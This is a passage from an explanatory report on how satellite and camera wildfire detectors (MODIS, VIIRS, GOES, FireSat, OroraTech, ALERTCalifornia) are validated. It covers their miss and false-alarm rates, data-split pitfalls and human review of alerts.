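The 25 m² fire fails the second step because it produces a gap of only about 3 K. By the same formula, a 1,000 K fire on 300 K ground would need to cover a little over 100 m² to produce a 10 K gap.

VIIRS software follows a similar sequence with different thresholds. According to the user guide by Schroeder, Giglio and Hall (2025), *Collection 2 Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS) 375-m Active Fire Product*, a night-time pixel becomes a candidate if it is above 295 K and the gap is more than 10 K. The 25 m² fire passes this test, and also the comparison with neighbours if the surrounding ground is fairly uniform. The daytime thresholds are 325 K and 25 K, so VIIRS would miss the same fire on the same ground by day. These thresholds must be higher because sunlight reflected from metal roofs and bare sand also raises the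 4-micrometre reading.

Many of the rules were added to correct specific errors. An earlier version of the MODIS product had a false-alarm rate of about 35% in the Brazilian Amazon, associated with small forest clearings that were warmer than the surrounding trees, so Giglio and colleagues added the clearing test. Without an extra rule, VIIRS can miss very intense fires. Its 4-micrometre channel cannot measure above 367 K, and far beyond that the stored number wraps round and the pixel reads 208 K, or −65 °C. The rule catches these pixels by checking whether the 4-micrometre channel gives a lower temperature than the 11-micrometre one.

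Engineers can trace a wrong result in hand-written software to a particular rule, which they usually cannot do with a neural network. But hand-written software still has bugs. Until May 2025, the monthly VIIRS files often labelled obvious fixed heat sources as presumed vegetation fires. Anyone who trained a detector on those labels would have taught it the same mistake.

The confidence grades are easy to misread as probabilities. The MODIS score is the geometric mean of up to five partial scores, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. One partial score falls to zero when four or more of the eight adjacent pixels are cloudy, so a real daytime fire at the edge of a cloud bank can get zero confidence. VIIRS gives its "high" grade to pixels that saturate the sensor, and its "low" grade mostly to daytime pixels that are affected by glint or are less than 15 K warmer than their surroundings.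 A fire service that acted only on high-confidence alerts would therefore tend to respond to large fires and miss young ones.

### Checking a fire map against a sharper image

To validate a fire map, researchers need an independent record of what was burning as the satellite passed. For MODIS on the Terra satellite, that record came from ASTER, a second instrument on board. ASTER imaged a narrow strip below the satellite in 30 m pixels at the same moment as MODIS, and could detect flames covering as little as about 4 m².

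Giglio and colleagues compared MODIS fire detections with 2,466 ASTER scenes from 2001 to 2006, each 60 km across. They counted an omission error if ASTER showed fire inside a MODIS pixel that the software had not flagged. If MODIS reported a fire and ASTER showed none in that pixel or next to it, they looked at the image themselves before counting a commission error.

VIIRS flies on other satellites, which don't carry ASTER. For the first assessment of VIIRS, Schroeder and colleagues used Google Earth to check what was at the locations of daytime detections from 12 regions.

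| Product and fires counted | Real fires missed | Reports that were false |
|---|---|---|
| MODIS, all sizes, worldwide | 86.2% | 1.2% by day, none of 838 at night |
| MODIS, all sizes, Australia and New Zealand | 74% | – |
| MODIS, all sizes, Middle East | 93% | – |
| MODIS, 140 or more ASTER fire pixels | under 10% | – |
| VIIRS, nominal confidence, day | – | 0.03% worldwide, 1.2% in eastern China |
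| VIIRS, low confidence, day | – | 6% worldwide, nearly 40% in eastern China |

The miss rate is as high as 86.2% because most of the fires ASTER can detect are tiny. It falls as fires grow and levels off at about 5%, because thick smoke can hide parts of even a very large fire and burnt ground beside the flames weakens the contrast. Giglio and colleagues also attribute most of the regional variation to fire size. A detection rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the size of the fires.

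The false-alarm rates are shares of the reported fires, whereas the base-rate example at the start used shares of all fire-free pixels. Although no false alarms were found among 838 night-time reports, the true rate could be as high as 0.4% by the rule of three, or higher if many of the reports came from the same few fires.

Several choices make the MODIS results look better than a fire service might find them. Giglio and colleagues did not count steel mills and other industrial heat sources as false alarms, because users can filter out places that are hot every day. This is fair for a product that reports heat, but a fire service that sent a crew to a steel mill would count it as a false alarm. Many of the scenes were also the ones in which MODIS had found the most fires, so areas where it missed every fire were less likely to be included. ASTER covered only the ground almost directly below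 the satellite, where MODIS pixels are smallest. Pixels towards the edges of the image cover more ground, so the same fire stands out less.

Nobody can repeat the comparison with recent fires because ASTER's shortwave infrared channels failed in 2007, and NASA plans to end Terra's observations on 1 December 2026.

The evidence for the VIIRS false-alarm rates is weaker. A Google Earth image can reveal a factory roof, but it was usually taken on another day, so it can't show whether a field was burning when VIIRS reported a fire. The true rates are probably higher. The check also can't measure how many fires VIIRS misses, because it only examines fires that VIIRS reported.

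VIIRS detects more fire pixels than MODIS. On 1 March 2016, in the Lower Mekong region of south-east Asia, VIIRS flagged 9,643 fire pixels by day, while the MODIS instruments on the Terra and Aqua satellites flagged 606 and 361. At night VIIRS flagged 4,608, and the two MODIS instruments flagged 58 and 22. Part of the difference is due to pixel size. About seven VIIRS pixels fit into one MODIS pixel, so a large fire produces more VIIRS detections even if both instruments detect it equally well, but this does not explain the whole difference.

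### Watching from geostationary orbit

A VIIRS satellite passes over most places only a few times a day. The GOES weather satellites, run by the US agency NOAA, are geostationary. Each stays above one point on the equator and can photograph a region every 5 to 15 minutes, but from about 36,000 km away. Their infrared pixels are 2 km wide directly below the satellite and about 4 km wide in California and Oregon. A 25 m² fire adds about 3% to the radiation from a 2 km pixel and less than 1% to that from a 4 km pixel, so GOES can't detect the fire until it grows.

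Researchers usually test the standard GOES fire product by comparing it with VIIRS, using images taken within a few minutes of each other. The two satellites view a fire from different angles, which can shift its apparent position by several kilometres. *Fire Detection Misalignments Between GOES ABI and VIIRS* (2026) compared a year of detections in the western United States, the Brazilian state of Amazonas and Patagonia, and found such a mismatch in about 12% of GOES detections.

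How a tester treats these cases changes the result more than most software improvements would. If a GOES detection counts as correct only when VIIRS saw fire in exactly the same pixel, the estimated false-alarm rate is 26–36%. If a VIIRS fire in any adjacent pixel also counts, the rate is 7–15%. The second rule is a fairer test of the detector, but a crew may still have to search several kilometres from the reported position. Wider windows raise the scores further, but they also begin to match detections with unrelated fires. In California, a window of 7 by 7 pixels is 28 km across.

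GOES misses most small fires under any of these rules. Where VIIRS had at least one detection, GOES detected a fire in the same pixel 10–15% of the time, and within a 5-by-5-pixel window 25–36% of the time. The probability of a GOES detection generally rose with the number of VIIRS detections.

NOAA is also developing the Next Generation Fire System (NGFS), which applies newer software to the same GOES images. The system aims to detect fires consistently with expert analysis of the images, according to *Next Generation Fire System*, the website of CIMSS, the University of Wisconsin institute that hosts the system's output. NOAA still classes NGFS as experimental and expects it to become fully operational later in 2026.

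Watch Duty's *Next Generation Fire System (NGFS) Heat Detections*, a help page from a fire-alert app that uses the data, reports a delay of as little as one minute after a fire's radiation reaches the satellite. It lists the smallest detected fires as a quarter of an acre, about 1,000 m². The size is physically plausible, because 1,000 m² of flame at 1,000 K would more than double the 4-micrometre reading of a 2 km pixel. But the size of the smallest detected fire doesn't show what share of such fires the system detects or how often it raises false alarms. An agency choosing between NGFS and the older GOES product would need both rates, measured on the same fires.

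### Why random splits inflate scores

Machine learning might extract more information from the same coarse images. A learned detector needs many labelled examples, and for geostationary satellites most developers take the labels from VIIRS. They train the detector on some of the examples and test it on the rest. The simplest way to split the examples, setting aside a random share of the labelled pixels (say, a fifth), gives misleadingly high scores.

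If 20% of pixels are randomly assigned to the test set, the chance that all eight neighbours of a test pixel in the middle of a large fire are also in the test set is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000. Almost every such pixel therefore has a neighbour in the training set, with the same smoke, vegetation and angle of sunlight. Many detectors also use the surrounding 3 by 3 block as input, and the blocks around two side-by-side pixels share six of their nine measurements. On a geostationary satellite, the training set may also contain the same pixel from five minutes earlier. A model can then score well by recognising fires from its training data, just as it can learn that a particular factory roof is not a fire.

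Testers can address this by keeping whole regions and whole periods out of the training data. Regions differ in soils, vegetation and buildings, while seasons differ in weather and sun angles. Testers need to hold out both, because a model that works on next year's fires in Texas may still fail in British Columbia.

The proportion of fire-free pixels in the test set also affects how reliable a detector's alarms appear. Developers usually discard most fire-free pixels before training so that they don't vastly outnumber the fire pixels. If the test set were thinned in the same way, to 20 fire-free pixels for every fire pixel, the invented detector from the base-rate example would be right in 98% of its alarms instead of about 1%. Testers therefore have to calculate the false-alarm rate on complete images.

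### Learned detectors against the standard products

Vanunu, Nadler and Karnieli (2026), in *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection*, separated their training and test data by both time and place. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on GOES images from 2022 and 2023, mainly from the southern United States and northern Mexico, and tested it on 2024 images from five regions. Three of these regions (California–Oregon, Arizona–Utah and British Columbia) were new to the model, while Texas and Georgia had also supplied training data.

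The model outperformed the standard GOES product in every region, with F1 scores 0.16 to 0.38 higher. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of reported fires that are real, with recall, the share of real fires that are detected. In a separate comparison of 51 past fires, the model detected 26 before either VIIRS or the standard GOES product did, and the standard product was first for six.

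At night the standard product detected only about 3% of the fires in the reference data (a recall of 0.03). This may be partly because VIIRS is so sensitive at night. According to the VIIRS user guide, the 375 m product finds about 17 times as many fire pixels at night as a coarser 750 m product from the same instrument, but only three times as many by day. A coarse detector would therefore miss many more small fires at night, even if it worked equally well at all hours. The learned model did much better against the same reference data, so the sensitivity of VIIRS at night does not explain its advantage.

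In *Construction and Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Near-Real-Time Fire Detection*, Vanunu, Nadler and Karnieli (2026) trained several models for a European geostationary weather satellite that was launched in 2022 and has fire-detecting pixels 1 km wide. They report that the 1 km models had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.61, up to 0.36 higher than those of the existing rule-based products, and detected large fires 32 to 70 minutes earlier on average. In an earlier study they cite, a rule-based product for the same satellite missed up to 68% of fires.

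An F1 score of 0.6 is an improvement but still leaves many errors. If precision and recall are equal, four in ten of the fire pixels the detector reports have no matching VIIRS fire, and it misses four in ten of the fires that VIIRS detected.

The European data split is also weaker for some regions. The researchers used data from the Balkans, the Middle East and Nigeria only for testing, but used data from Spain, Portugal, Germany and Turkey for both training and testing. In months used for both, they assigned different calendar days to each. This prevents the same image from appearing in both sets, but a fire that burned for a week could still supply training pixels one day and test pixels the next. The scores from the regions with no training data are therefore more trustworthy.

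### Fires missing from the reference data

No data split can correct errors in the reference data. In both of these studies, VIIRS supplied both the training labels and the reference data for the main accuracy test. If VIIRS wrongly labels a hot roof as a fire, a model that does the same is scored as correct. If the model detects a real fire that VIIRS missed, the test counts the detection as a false alarm. The comparisons of detection times partly avoid this problem because they use fires that agencies had mapped on the ground or from other images. But agencies are more likely to map fires that grew large, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the many fires that stayed small.

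Some fires go undetected by both the satellite being tested and the satellite used to check it. Giglio and colleagues could not properly measure how often MODIS misses fires burning under a forest canopy, because ASTER rarely detected them either. Cloud can also hide fires from both satellites. CIRA's *VIIRS Active Fire Quick Guide* (2022) explains that the cloud mask marks areas where the software did not attempt to find fires. If both the product and the reference exclude cloudy pixels, the published miss rate applies only to clear skies. For example, if a detector finds 80% of fires in clear weather but cloud hides 30% of all fires, its validated detection rate would be 80% even though it finds only 56% of fires overall.

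Timing leaves further gaps. If a satellite passes every 12 hours and fires start at random times, it has a one in four chance of passing over a fire that lasts three hours. According to the user guide, middle latitudes get three to four observations a day, but these cluster around 1:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. A grass fire that starts at 4 p.m. and is out by 7 p.m. may never enter the reference data.

The overpass times also limit how well these tests can assess geostationary detectors. Vanunu and colleagues scored their American model on images taken within 2.5 minutes of a VIIRS pass. A detector that receives an image every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day for each pixel, and this method can check only a few of them. The accuracy scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector works in the early morning or evening, when the sun is low and reflections fall in different places.

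Reports from people on the ground could fill some of these gaps. *Fire Detection Misalignments* counts them among the most accurate references available, but notes that they may cover only limited areas and that agencies often don't publish them. The reported times can also be wrong, since a fire log may record when someone called or a crew arrived, not when the fire began. In NOAA's example from Inyo County, California, an NGFS detection was available 10 minutes before the first emergency call. That was useful to the fire service, but it doesn't show how long the fire had been burning.

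A wrong start time in the log can also make a correct detection look like a false alarm. If a fire starts at 14:00, a satellite detects it at 14:10 and the logged start is 14:30, a strict comparison would count the detection as false. A tester can accept any detection within an hour of the logged time, but as with the wider matching windows for GOES, this makes a false alarm more likely to match a real fire by chance.

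## Testing FireSat and other new fire-detection satellites

FireSat is a new fleet of satellites designed only to find fires, unlike GOES and VIIRS, which have many other uses. Its first three operational satellites reached orbit on 7 July 2026. Earth Fire Alliance, a nonprofit founded in California in 2024, runs the programme. According to Google Research's *FireSat*, the company Muon Space builds and operates the satellites for the Alliance, and Google Research contributed to their design. The Los Angeles Times' *New FireSat satellites promise faster wildfire detection over California and beyond* (2026) reports that three funders, Google, the Bezos Earth Fund and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, gave the project $69 million to get started.

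Muon Space launched a test satellite, Protoflight, on 14 March 2025. Muon Space (2026) reports that Protoflight collected more than a million infrared images in its first year, and that the three new satellites will together pass over every fire-prone region at least twice a day. The Alliance eventually wants more than 50 satellites. In its launch statement, reprinted in HeliOps' *First EFA Operational FireSats Reach Orbit*, it promises a pass at least every hour by 2029 and every 20 minutes in the early 2030s. A year earlier, in slides for the Alliance, Masback (2025) expected the fleet to reach 20-minute passes in 2029. The Alliance still has to find money for the fleet. In KUNC's *Nonprofit seeks to aid wildfire managers, researchers with ‘purpose-built’ satellites* (2026), its chief scientist, Michael Falkowski, promises fire agencies free data and mentions insurers, utilities and the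 national security sector as possible sources of income.

### What the satellites have shown in orbit

Masback's slides also give a false-positive rate under 5%, coverage of 99% of the world's wildfires, and detection of hotspots 5 metres across. These are design goals from when the only FireSat in orbit was still in its first months of testing. "Coverage" probably means that the satellites will pass over the places where 99% of wildfires burn, which is much easier than detecting 99% of them.

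The test satellite's best-known detection is a small roadside fire near Medford, Oregon, in June 2025. Google's *Check out the first images of wildfires detected by FireSat* describes the fire as relatively cool and reports that no other space-based system detected it. This is evidence that the sensor can detect fires that others miss. But Google doesn't give the fire's size or say whether a VIIRS satellite passed over while it was burning. VIIRS can miss a short fire that burns between passes.

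Muon Space's *Earth Fire Alliance Releases First Wildfire Images from FireSat* claims that the images "demonstrate detection of fires as small as 5×5 meters" and show that the instrument can distinguish wildfires from industrial heat and sunlit surfaces. It gives no measured fire sizes and no count of correct and incorrect detections. Google's *Three new satellites join the fight against wildfires* makes a weaker claim, that the test satellite demonstrated the potential of a sensor designed for such small fires. The four good images that the Alliance released in July 2025 can't show how often the satellite misses a fire. By spring 2026, the Alliance had more than a million images to choose from.

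The operational satellites took their first images about three weeks after launch. According to Earth Fire Alliance (2026), the images showed several small, cool fires on farmland around Dubbo, Australia, which the Alliance associates with managed burns. The next day the satellites detected a single hotspot in the hills near Porto, and partners in Portugal confirmed on the ground that it was the last stage of a small wildfire. That check makes the Porto detection better evidence than most. But with only one report checked and confirmed, we can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that as many as 95% of the system's reports are false.

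The three months planned for checks ended in early October. Earth Fire Alliance's *NEWSROOM* lists a 5 October television report about Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, reviewing new images. The Alliance introduced a calibration and validation campaign on 22 October. Neither the operators nor anyone independent of them appears to have published a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for FireSat so far.

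The first users will be fire agencies and scientists in the Alliance's Early Adopter programme. Bezos Earth Fund (2026) lists participants in California, Colorado, Oregon, Texas, the Amazon region, Africa, Australia and Portugal. The Alliance's director, Brian Collins, told Hoey, in *Why FireSat could transform the global response to wildfire threats*, that the first eight agencies would help work out how to feed the data into the software they already use. That is a useful part of validation, because agencies must be able to open the alerts to use them, but it won't reveal missed fires unless the agencies also compare the alerts with their own fire records.

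### Fifty-metre pixels and five-metre fires

Many descriptions of FireSat confuse the smallest fire it should detect with the size of its pixels. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026), a paper on satellite scheduling, gives FireSat a "5 m × 5 m pixel resolution". The real ground sample distance, the spacing of the pixels on the ground, is 50 metres directly below the satellite, according to Earth Fire Alliance's July 2025 release. Pixels are larger towards the edges of the 1,500 km strip, and Masback's slides give an average of 80 metres.

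A detection therefore places a fire somewhere in a square 50 to 80 metres wide. That is still a great improvement on the 375 metres of VIIRS, especially for a crew searching in forest. The Los Angeles Times overstates the gain by comparing the width of a VIIRS pixel (1,230 feet) with the width of the smallest fire FireSat should detect (16 feet). VIIRS has detected a smaller fire, the 5 m² bonfire near Rio de Janeiro, though at night and under good conditions. FireSat could detect such fires reliably, by day as well as at night, but only an error rate can show whether it does.

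The 5-metre figure also depends on how hot the fire is. The 140 K rise calculated earlier is for a 25 m² fire burning at 1,000 K in a 50-metre pixel. In an 80-metre pixel the rise is about 97 K, which would still be easy to detect. If the same area smoulders at 600 K, the rise is only 47 K in the smaller pixel and 26 K in the larger one, and a metal roof in the sun can be that much warmer than the fields around it.

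Clouds are another limit. The sensor can see through thin clouds at most, though Muon Space says it can see through smoke and clouds.

The goal of under 5% false positives needs a definition before anyone can test it. It presumably means that under 5% of reported fires are false, because a limit of 5% of fire-free pixels would allow far too many false alarms. California covers about 400,000 km², or about 63 million pixels of 80 metres, so that limit would allow 3 million false alarms each time the satellites scanned the state. But the share of reports that are false depends on how many fires are burning. If the system raises five false alarms a day in California, the share is 5% on a day when it also reports 95 real fires and 71% on a winter day when it reports two.

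More frequent passes make the false-alarm limit harder to meet. A limit of five false alarms allows one mistake in 25 million pixel readings with two scans a day, but only one in 900 million with a scan every 20 minutes. Software can help by merging repeated alarms from the same roof, but the full fleet will still need a much better detector than the first three satellites do.

### Comparing a place with its own past

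Google Research hopes to detect fires by comparing each new image of a place with the previous thousand images of the same spot, taking account of local weather and nearby infrastructure. The MODIS and VIIRS rules instead compare each pixel's temperature with that of its neighbours.

In an invented example, the software uses past images taken at the same hour in similar weather to predict that a dry field will read 310 K, with a standard deviation of 3 K, and a factory roof 335 K, with a standard deviation of 5 K. Both now read 340 K. A test that compares each spot with its surroundings might flag both, since the roof is 30 K hotter than the fields around it. Compared with their own histories, the roof is one standard deviation above normal and the field is ten, so the software flags only the field.

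Ordinary variation doesn't follow a bell curve, because sunlight glints off water on some days and not others, farmers harvest fields, and someone builds a solar park. If it did, a threshold of six standard deviations would produce about one false alarm in a billion readings, roughly the rate that a fleet imaging California every 20 minutes would need. A thousand images are also too few to show how often such things happen at one spot. By the rule of three, a thousand fire-free images without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate there is below 3 in 1,000, so the developers have to pool evidence from many similar places.

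The image history also takes time to build up. At two images a day, collecting a thousand takes about 16 months, so the new satellites would reach that number in late 2027, or later in cloudy regions. At one image every 20 minutes, it takes two weeks, but the images all come from the same season and show little of how the place looks in other seasons.

Fire changes the ground it burns, so past observations of unburnt forest become a poor guide to the same place afterwards. In the Ontario image that Google published, the sun had made a burn scar from 2020 warmer than the land around it. A peat fire that smoulders for months creates the reverse problem, because its heat gradually becomes part of the software's baseline.

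There seems to be no published test of how well the method works that includes data, a baseline and error rates. Van Arsdale (2024), in *A breakthrough in wildfire detection*, writes that Google flew the sensors over controlled burns to validate its detection model for smaller fires and to collect baseline data for the AI. He doesn't report how many burns there were, how many the model missed or how many false alarms it raised. Google Research still describes the use of AI on FireSat data as a future step. A fair test would compare the method with a neighbour test on the same FireSat images, because a comparison with VIIRS alone would mix the benefit of the method with that of the sharper sensor.

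### OroraTech's continuous validation

OroraTech, a company in Munich, has published more about its errors. It sells a fire-alert service that combines data from more than 35 satellites, most of them public. Since March 2026, eight of its own satellites have been running as a trial service that scans twice each afternoon, when fires burn most strongly and after VIIRS has passed over.

In a May 2026 talk, *A Low-Latency, Multi-Sensor Framework For Global Wildfire Intelligence*, OroraTech's data engineering lead, Dmitry Rashkovetsky, described how the company checks this service. OroraTech continuously estimates its detection performance from incoming reference data and user feedback. This running comparison can reveal a fault within days, whereas a one-off validation describes the system as it was during the test. Rashkovetsky showed an example of such a fault from FY-3E, a Chinese weather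 satellite whose images contained stripes of false warmth that detection software took for heat on the ground.

Continuous validation finds false alarms more easily than missed fires. A user who drives to an alert and finds a greenhouse can report the error, but a missed fire produces no alert for users to check. The miss stays out of the statistics unless another satellite or a fire-service record reveals it.

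OroraTech reports in its slides that the European Space Agency (ESA) independently validated its detections and found a 77% overlap with VIIRS and 96% with Europe's newest geostationary weather satellites. The slides don't define "overlap". The VIIRS figure could mean that 77% of OroraTech's detections had a VIIRS match, in which case the other 23% could be false alarms or fires that VIIRS missed. It could also mean that OroraTech detected 77% of the fires VIIRS found and missed the other 23%.

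*On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, including Rashkovetsky, 2026) reports a more detailed test of a neural network that runs on a small computer aboard the satellite and looks for fires in images with 200-metre pixels. The team had 839 recordings from August 2023 to August 2025 and kept 124 for the final test. A fire counts as found if the network flags any of its pixels, and each flagged cluster that touches no fire counts as a false alarm. The fastest version achieved an F1 score of 0.69 and the best 0.744. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the best version would miss about one fire in four, and about one in four of its reports would be false.

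Two features of the data probably inflate the network's scores. Every recording contained at least one confirmed fire, whereas most of what a satellite observes contains none, and adding fire-free recordings could only add false alarms. Rötzer and colleagues also split the data by recording, which doesn't by itself prevent recordings of the same fire from ending up in both the training and test sets. However, they calculated pixel scores on all valid pixels, only about 0.01% of which contained fire. Many detectors look better than they are because they are tested on data from which many fire-free pixels have been removed.

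Other fleets are at an earlier stage. ESA's *First light from the Hellenic Fire System* (2026) presents the first thermal image from four small satellites that Greece launched in May 2026, and credits it to OroraTech. The image shows Athens and several islands, so it is evidence that the camera works, but not yet that the system finds fires. Canada plans to launch its system, WildFireSat, in 2029.

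### A fire beside a factory

OroraTech automatically filters out industrial sites, solar panels and permanently hot places, using outside data and its own archive of thermal images. Any usable service needs such a filter, because a steelworks would otherwise set off an alarm on every pass, but the filter can also remove a real fire.

If the filter discards every detection in a furnace's 200-metre pixel and the eight pixels around it, a grass fire that starts at the edge of the furnace's pixel must spread 200 metres before it can trigger an alert. In dry grass and wind that might take only minutes, but the satellite may not return for hours.

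A better filter would compare the furnace with its own history, as Google proposes for FireSat. If the radiation from ordinary ground is one unit, a 25 m² fire at 1,000 K adds about 2.8 units to a 200-metre pixel. If a farmland pixel normally varies by 0.1 units, the fire is 28 standard deviations above normal. But the furnace pixel emits 10 units on average and varies by 3 as production rises and falls, so the same fire is less than one standard deviation above normal. It would have to grow to about 160 m² to pass a threshold of six standard deviations. Smaller pixels would help a great deal, because at 50 metres the fire would probably have a pixel to itself and add 45 units, as long as the filter didn't remove that pixel too.

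OroraTech's slides do not show which kind of filter it uses. The company also bases its confidence in a detection on weather, drought and whether several satellites detect the same fire. This should cut false alarms, but it could assign low confidence to a fire that starts on a damp day or that only one satellite can see.

Ordinary validation may never expose these misses, because if the reference product also removes industrial heat, both records will show no fire. A tester should therefore measure the miss rate separately for places near filtered sites. Real fires beside factories are rare, but the tester can add the calculated radiation of a small fire to real images of the site and check whether the system issues an alert.

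### From overpass to alert

The 20 minutes in FireSat's plans is the time between satellite passes. The total delay between a fire starting and someone being alerted includes the wait for the next pass, plus the time it takes to record the image, send the data to the ground and have software turn the data into an alert.

If a fire starts at a random time, the average wait until the next satellite pass is (g₁² + g₂² + …)/48 hours, where g₁, g₂ and so on are the gaps between passes in one day, in hours. Two passes 12 hours apart give an average wait of 6 hours. Two passes on the same afternoon, 2 hours apart, give 10.2 hours, because most fires then start in the 22-hour gap. OroraTech accepts the longer average wait to observe the hours when fires grow fastest, and other satellites partly fill the gap.

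OroraTech reports a global median delay of 49 minutes for its own satellites and expects less than 10 with the next generation. Rötzer and colleagues designed their on-board detector for the same 10-minute target. The satellite sends down a few kilobytes describing the fire instead of a whole image. To save more time, the detector skips converting raw sensor readings into calibrated temperatures, which the researchers acknowledge makes it more susceptible to sensor noise.

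With two evenly spaced passes a day, the average wait for a pass is six hours, so cutting the delay that follows from 49 minutes to 10 shortens the total of nearly seven hours by only about a tenth. With a pass every 20 minutes, the average wait is 10 minutes, and the same cut would reduce the total from 59 minutes to 20. OroraTech's customers call alerts more than an hour old "barely usable", so a 20-minute fleet with a slow data link could lose most of its advantage. The Alliance promises data in near real time but has published no measured delay for FireSat.

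### What an acceptance test should measure

A fire agency could settle most of these questions before it relies on a new constellation. It would first have the operator freeze the software. The two would also agree on what counts as a fire, an alert and a match, including whether detecting a farmer's managed burn is correct or a nuisance. Someone other than the operator should keep the reference records. Earth Fire Alliance and OroraTech announced a partnership in November 2025, so neither would be an ideal judge of the other.

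Planned burns are useful for checking whether a satellite misses fires, because crews know when each burn starts and how large it is. NASA's *FireSense Satellite Fleet* describes a campaign in April 2025 that measured such burns at a US Army base from the ground, the air and space at the same time. The campaign was designed to study fire behaviour and smoke, but the same setup could test a detector. Because crews burn in mild weather, the test would also need wildfires from agency records.

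Testers should report results separately for each fire size and land-cover type, and for day and night. Four sizes, five land-cover types, and day and night make 40 groups. Sixty fires per group are enough to estimate a detection rate near 80% to within about 10 percentage points, so the whole test needs 2,400 fires. One agency would take years to collect data on that many, but agencies on several continents could pool theirs. Measuring false alarms requires a different sample of complete images from ordinary days, including days without fires.

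An agency also needs to know what share of fires lead to a timely alert, because an operator could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate when that share is only about 25%. For example, if fires burn for six hours and satellites pass every 12 hours, half the fires burn out between passes. If the sky is clear for 70% of the rest, the detector finds 90% of the fires it can see, and 80% of the alerts arrive within half an hour, the agency hears in time about 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 25%, of all fires.

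Test results should give the full distribution of delays, counting undelivered alerts as late, because a median of 49 minutes doesn't show how slow the slowest tenth were. They should also include passes lost to a broken satellite or ground station. However good the detector is, the agency loses about a third of its passes if one of three satellites fails.

Finally, the test should cover a whole fire season that the developers haven't seen, with the software unchanged throughout. It should include at least one region that supplied no training data. The table compares these requirements with what the two operators have made public.

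| Measure | FireSat | OroraTech's own satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by fire size and land cover | Goal of 5 by 5 metres, no rates | F1 of 0.69–0.74 for all fires together |
| False alarms | Goal of under 5% | Part of the same F1 score |
| Delay from overpass to alert | No figure | Median of 49 minutes |
| Missed passes | Planned schedule only | Planned schedule only |
| Unseen fire season | No result | Training and test images from the same two years |

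FireSat's first data should reach Australian users around the start of the southern fire season, which could serve as a rehearsal. The first complete northern season with all three satellites will be 2027. KUNC reports that the Alliance hopes to have 20 or more satellites in orbit by 2029, so it has time to run a proper test before most of the fleet is built. Each new batch of sensors and each major software change would then need at least a shorter version of the test.

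## How people check AI fire alerts

Fire agencies usually have a person look at an AI alert before they send a crew. In California, staff at CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, check alerts from ALERTCalifornia, a network of nearly 1,300 cameras run by the University of California San Diego. Some figures on these checks have been published.

### One alert near Auburn

At 2:33 a.m. on 6 July 2025, the camera software flagged a possible fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. Staff at CAL FIRE's command centre in Grass Valley checked the alert and sent engines, and the crew put the fire out before it spread beyond an area 30 feet (9 metres) square, as Rogers reports in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*.

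Such an alert begins with a camera that turns full circle every two minutes, taking 12 photographs per turn. Software from DigitalPath, a Californian company, searches them for smoke. According to Microsoft, which helps to fund the network, the system also compares views from different cameras to verify the location. It then emails the nearest command centre and draws a red box around the suspected smoke on the centre's screen. The Qualcomm Institute's *AI Fire-Detection Tool Honored with “Innovations in Networking” Award by CENIC* adds that each alert includes an estimated position and a percentage of certainty.

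The reviewer must decide whether the image shows a wildfire, a farmer burning crop waste or fog in a valley, according to Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026). Staff can point a second camera at the site and zoom in. If they confirm a fire, they send engines and keep watching. A CAL FIRE official in San Luis Obispo County told Government Technology that staff add crews if they see the fire growing fast before the first engines arrive.

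### How often the cameras come first

CAL FIRE tried the software in six command centres in the summer of 2023 and extended it to all 21 that September. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023) reported on the trial. Phillip SeLegue, CAL FIRE's intelligence chief, gave figures for 2025 to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California* and KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026).

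| Period | Fires the cameras picked up | Of these, before any 911 call | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, six centres | – | 77 | Los Angeles Times |
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 (38%) | Rogers |
| 2025 | 3,600 | over 50% | SecurityInfoWatch |
| 2025 | – | 915 | KBIA |
| 2023 to October 2026 | – | 51% | Infobae |

The two figures for 2025 conflict, because half of 3,600 is 1,800, about twice 915. One count may include fires outside CAL FIRE's area or use a looser definition of "before", but neither report explains the difference.

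The cameras were first to report 636 of the 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's area in 2024, or about 8%. The 51% is probably a share of the fires the cameras picked up, although Infobae, relaying the New York Times, describes it as a share of the state's fires.

In Heydenfeldt's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (2025), SeLegue describes detection "before 911" as detection before the dispatch software created a record of the incident. The cameras would still count as first if a caller was already on the line but nobody had opened a record.

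### How many alerts are false

The number of alerts gives some idea of how many are false. In *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California*, Caulfield reports that at launch the software reduced 8 million images a day to about 100 alerts. That is roughly five a day for each command centre, a light load. But if the rate had held through 2024, the centres would have received about 36,600 alerts for 1,668 fires, and only one alert in 22 would have identified a new fire. This estimate is rough because several alerts may concern the same fire, others show real smoke from permitted burns, and the software has changed since launch. CAL FIRE could settle the question by publishing how many alerts its staff reject, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

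Known causes of false alerts include clouds and dust, which can look like smoke. DigitalPath also had to train its software to ignore steam from the Geysers, a group of geothermal power plants north of San Francisco. SeLegue says that trained staff review every alert. The cameras also help them reject false reports from people. Heydenfeldt says that someone in Santa Barbara County reported a boat on fire off the coast, and staff used the cameras to establish that it was a thick bank of sea fog, which the software had not flagged.

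### Company analysts and weather forecasters

Some agencies pay a company to check alerts before passing them on. Pano AI has cameras in 17 US states, and its analysts review every detection around the clock. In March 2026, its software flagged possible smoke in Arizona's Coconino National Forest. Analysts ruled out cloud and dust, then alerted the state's forest service and largest electricity company, and firefighters contained the fire before it grew past 7 acres (Los Angeles Times, *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection*, 2026). Confirmed alerts go to all the agencies involved at the same time, according to Pano AI's *PANO RAPID DETECT*.

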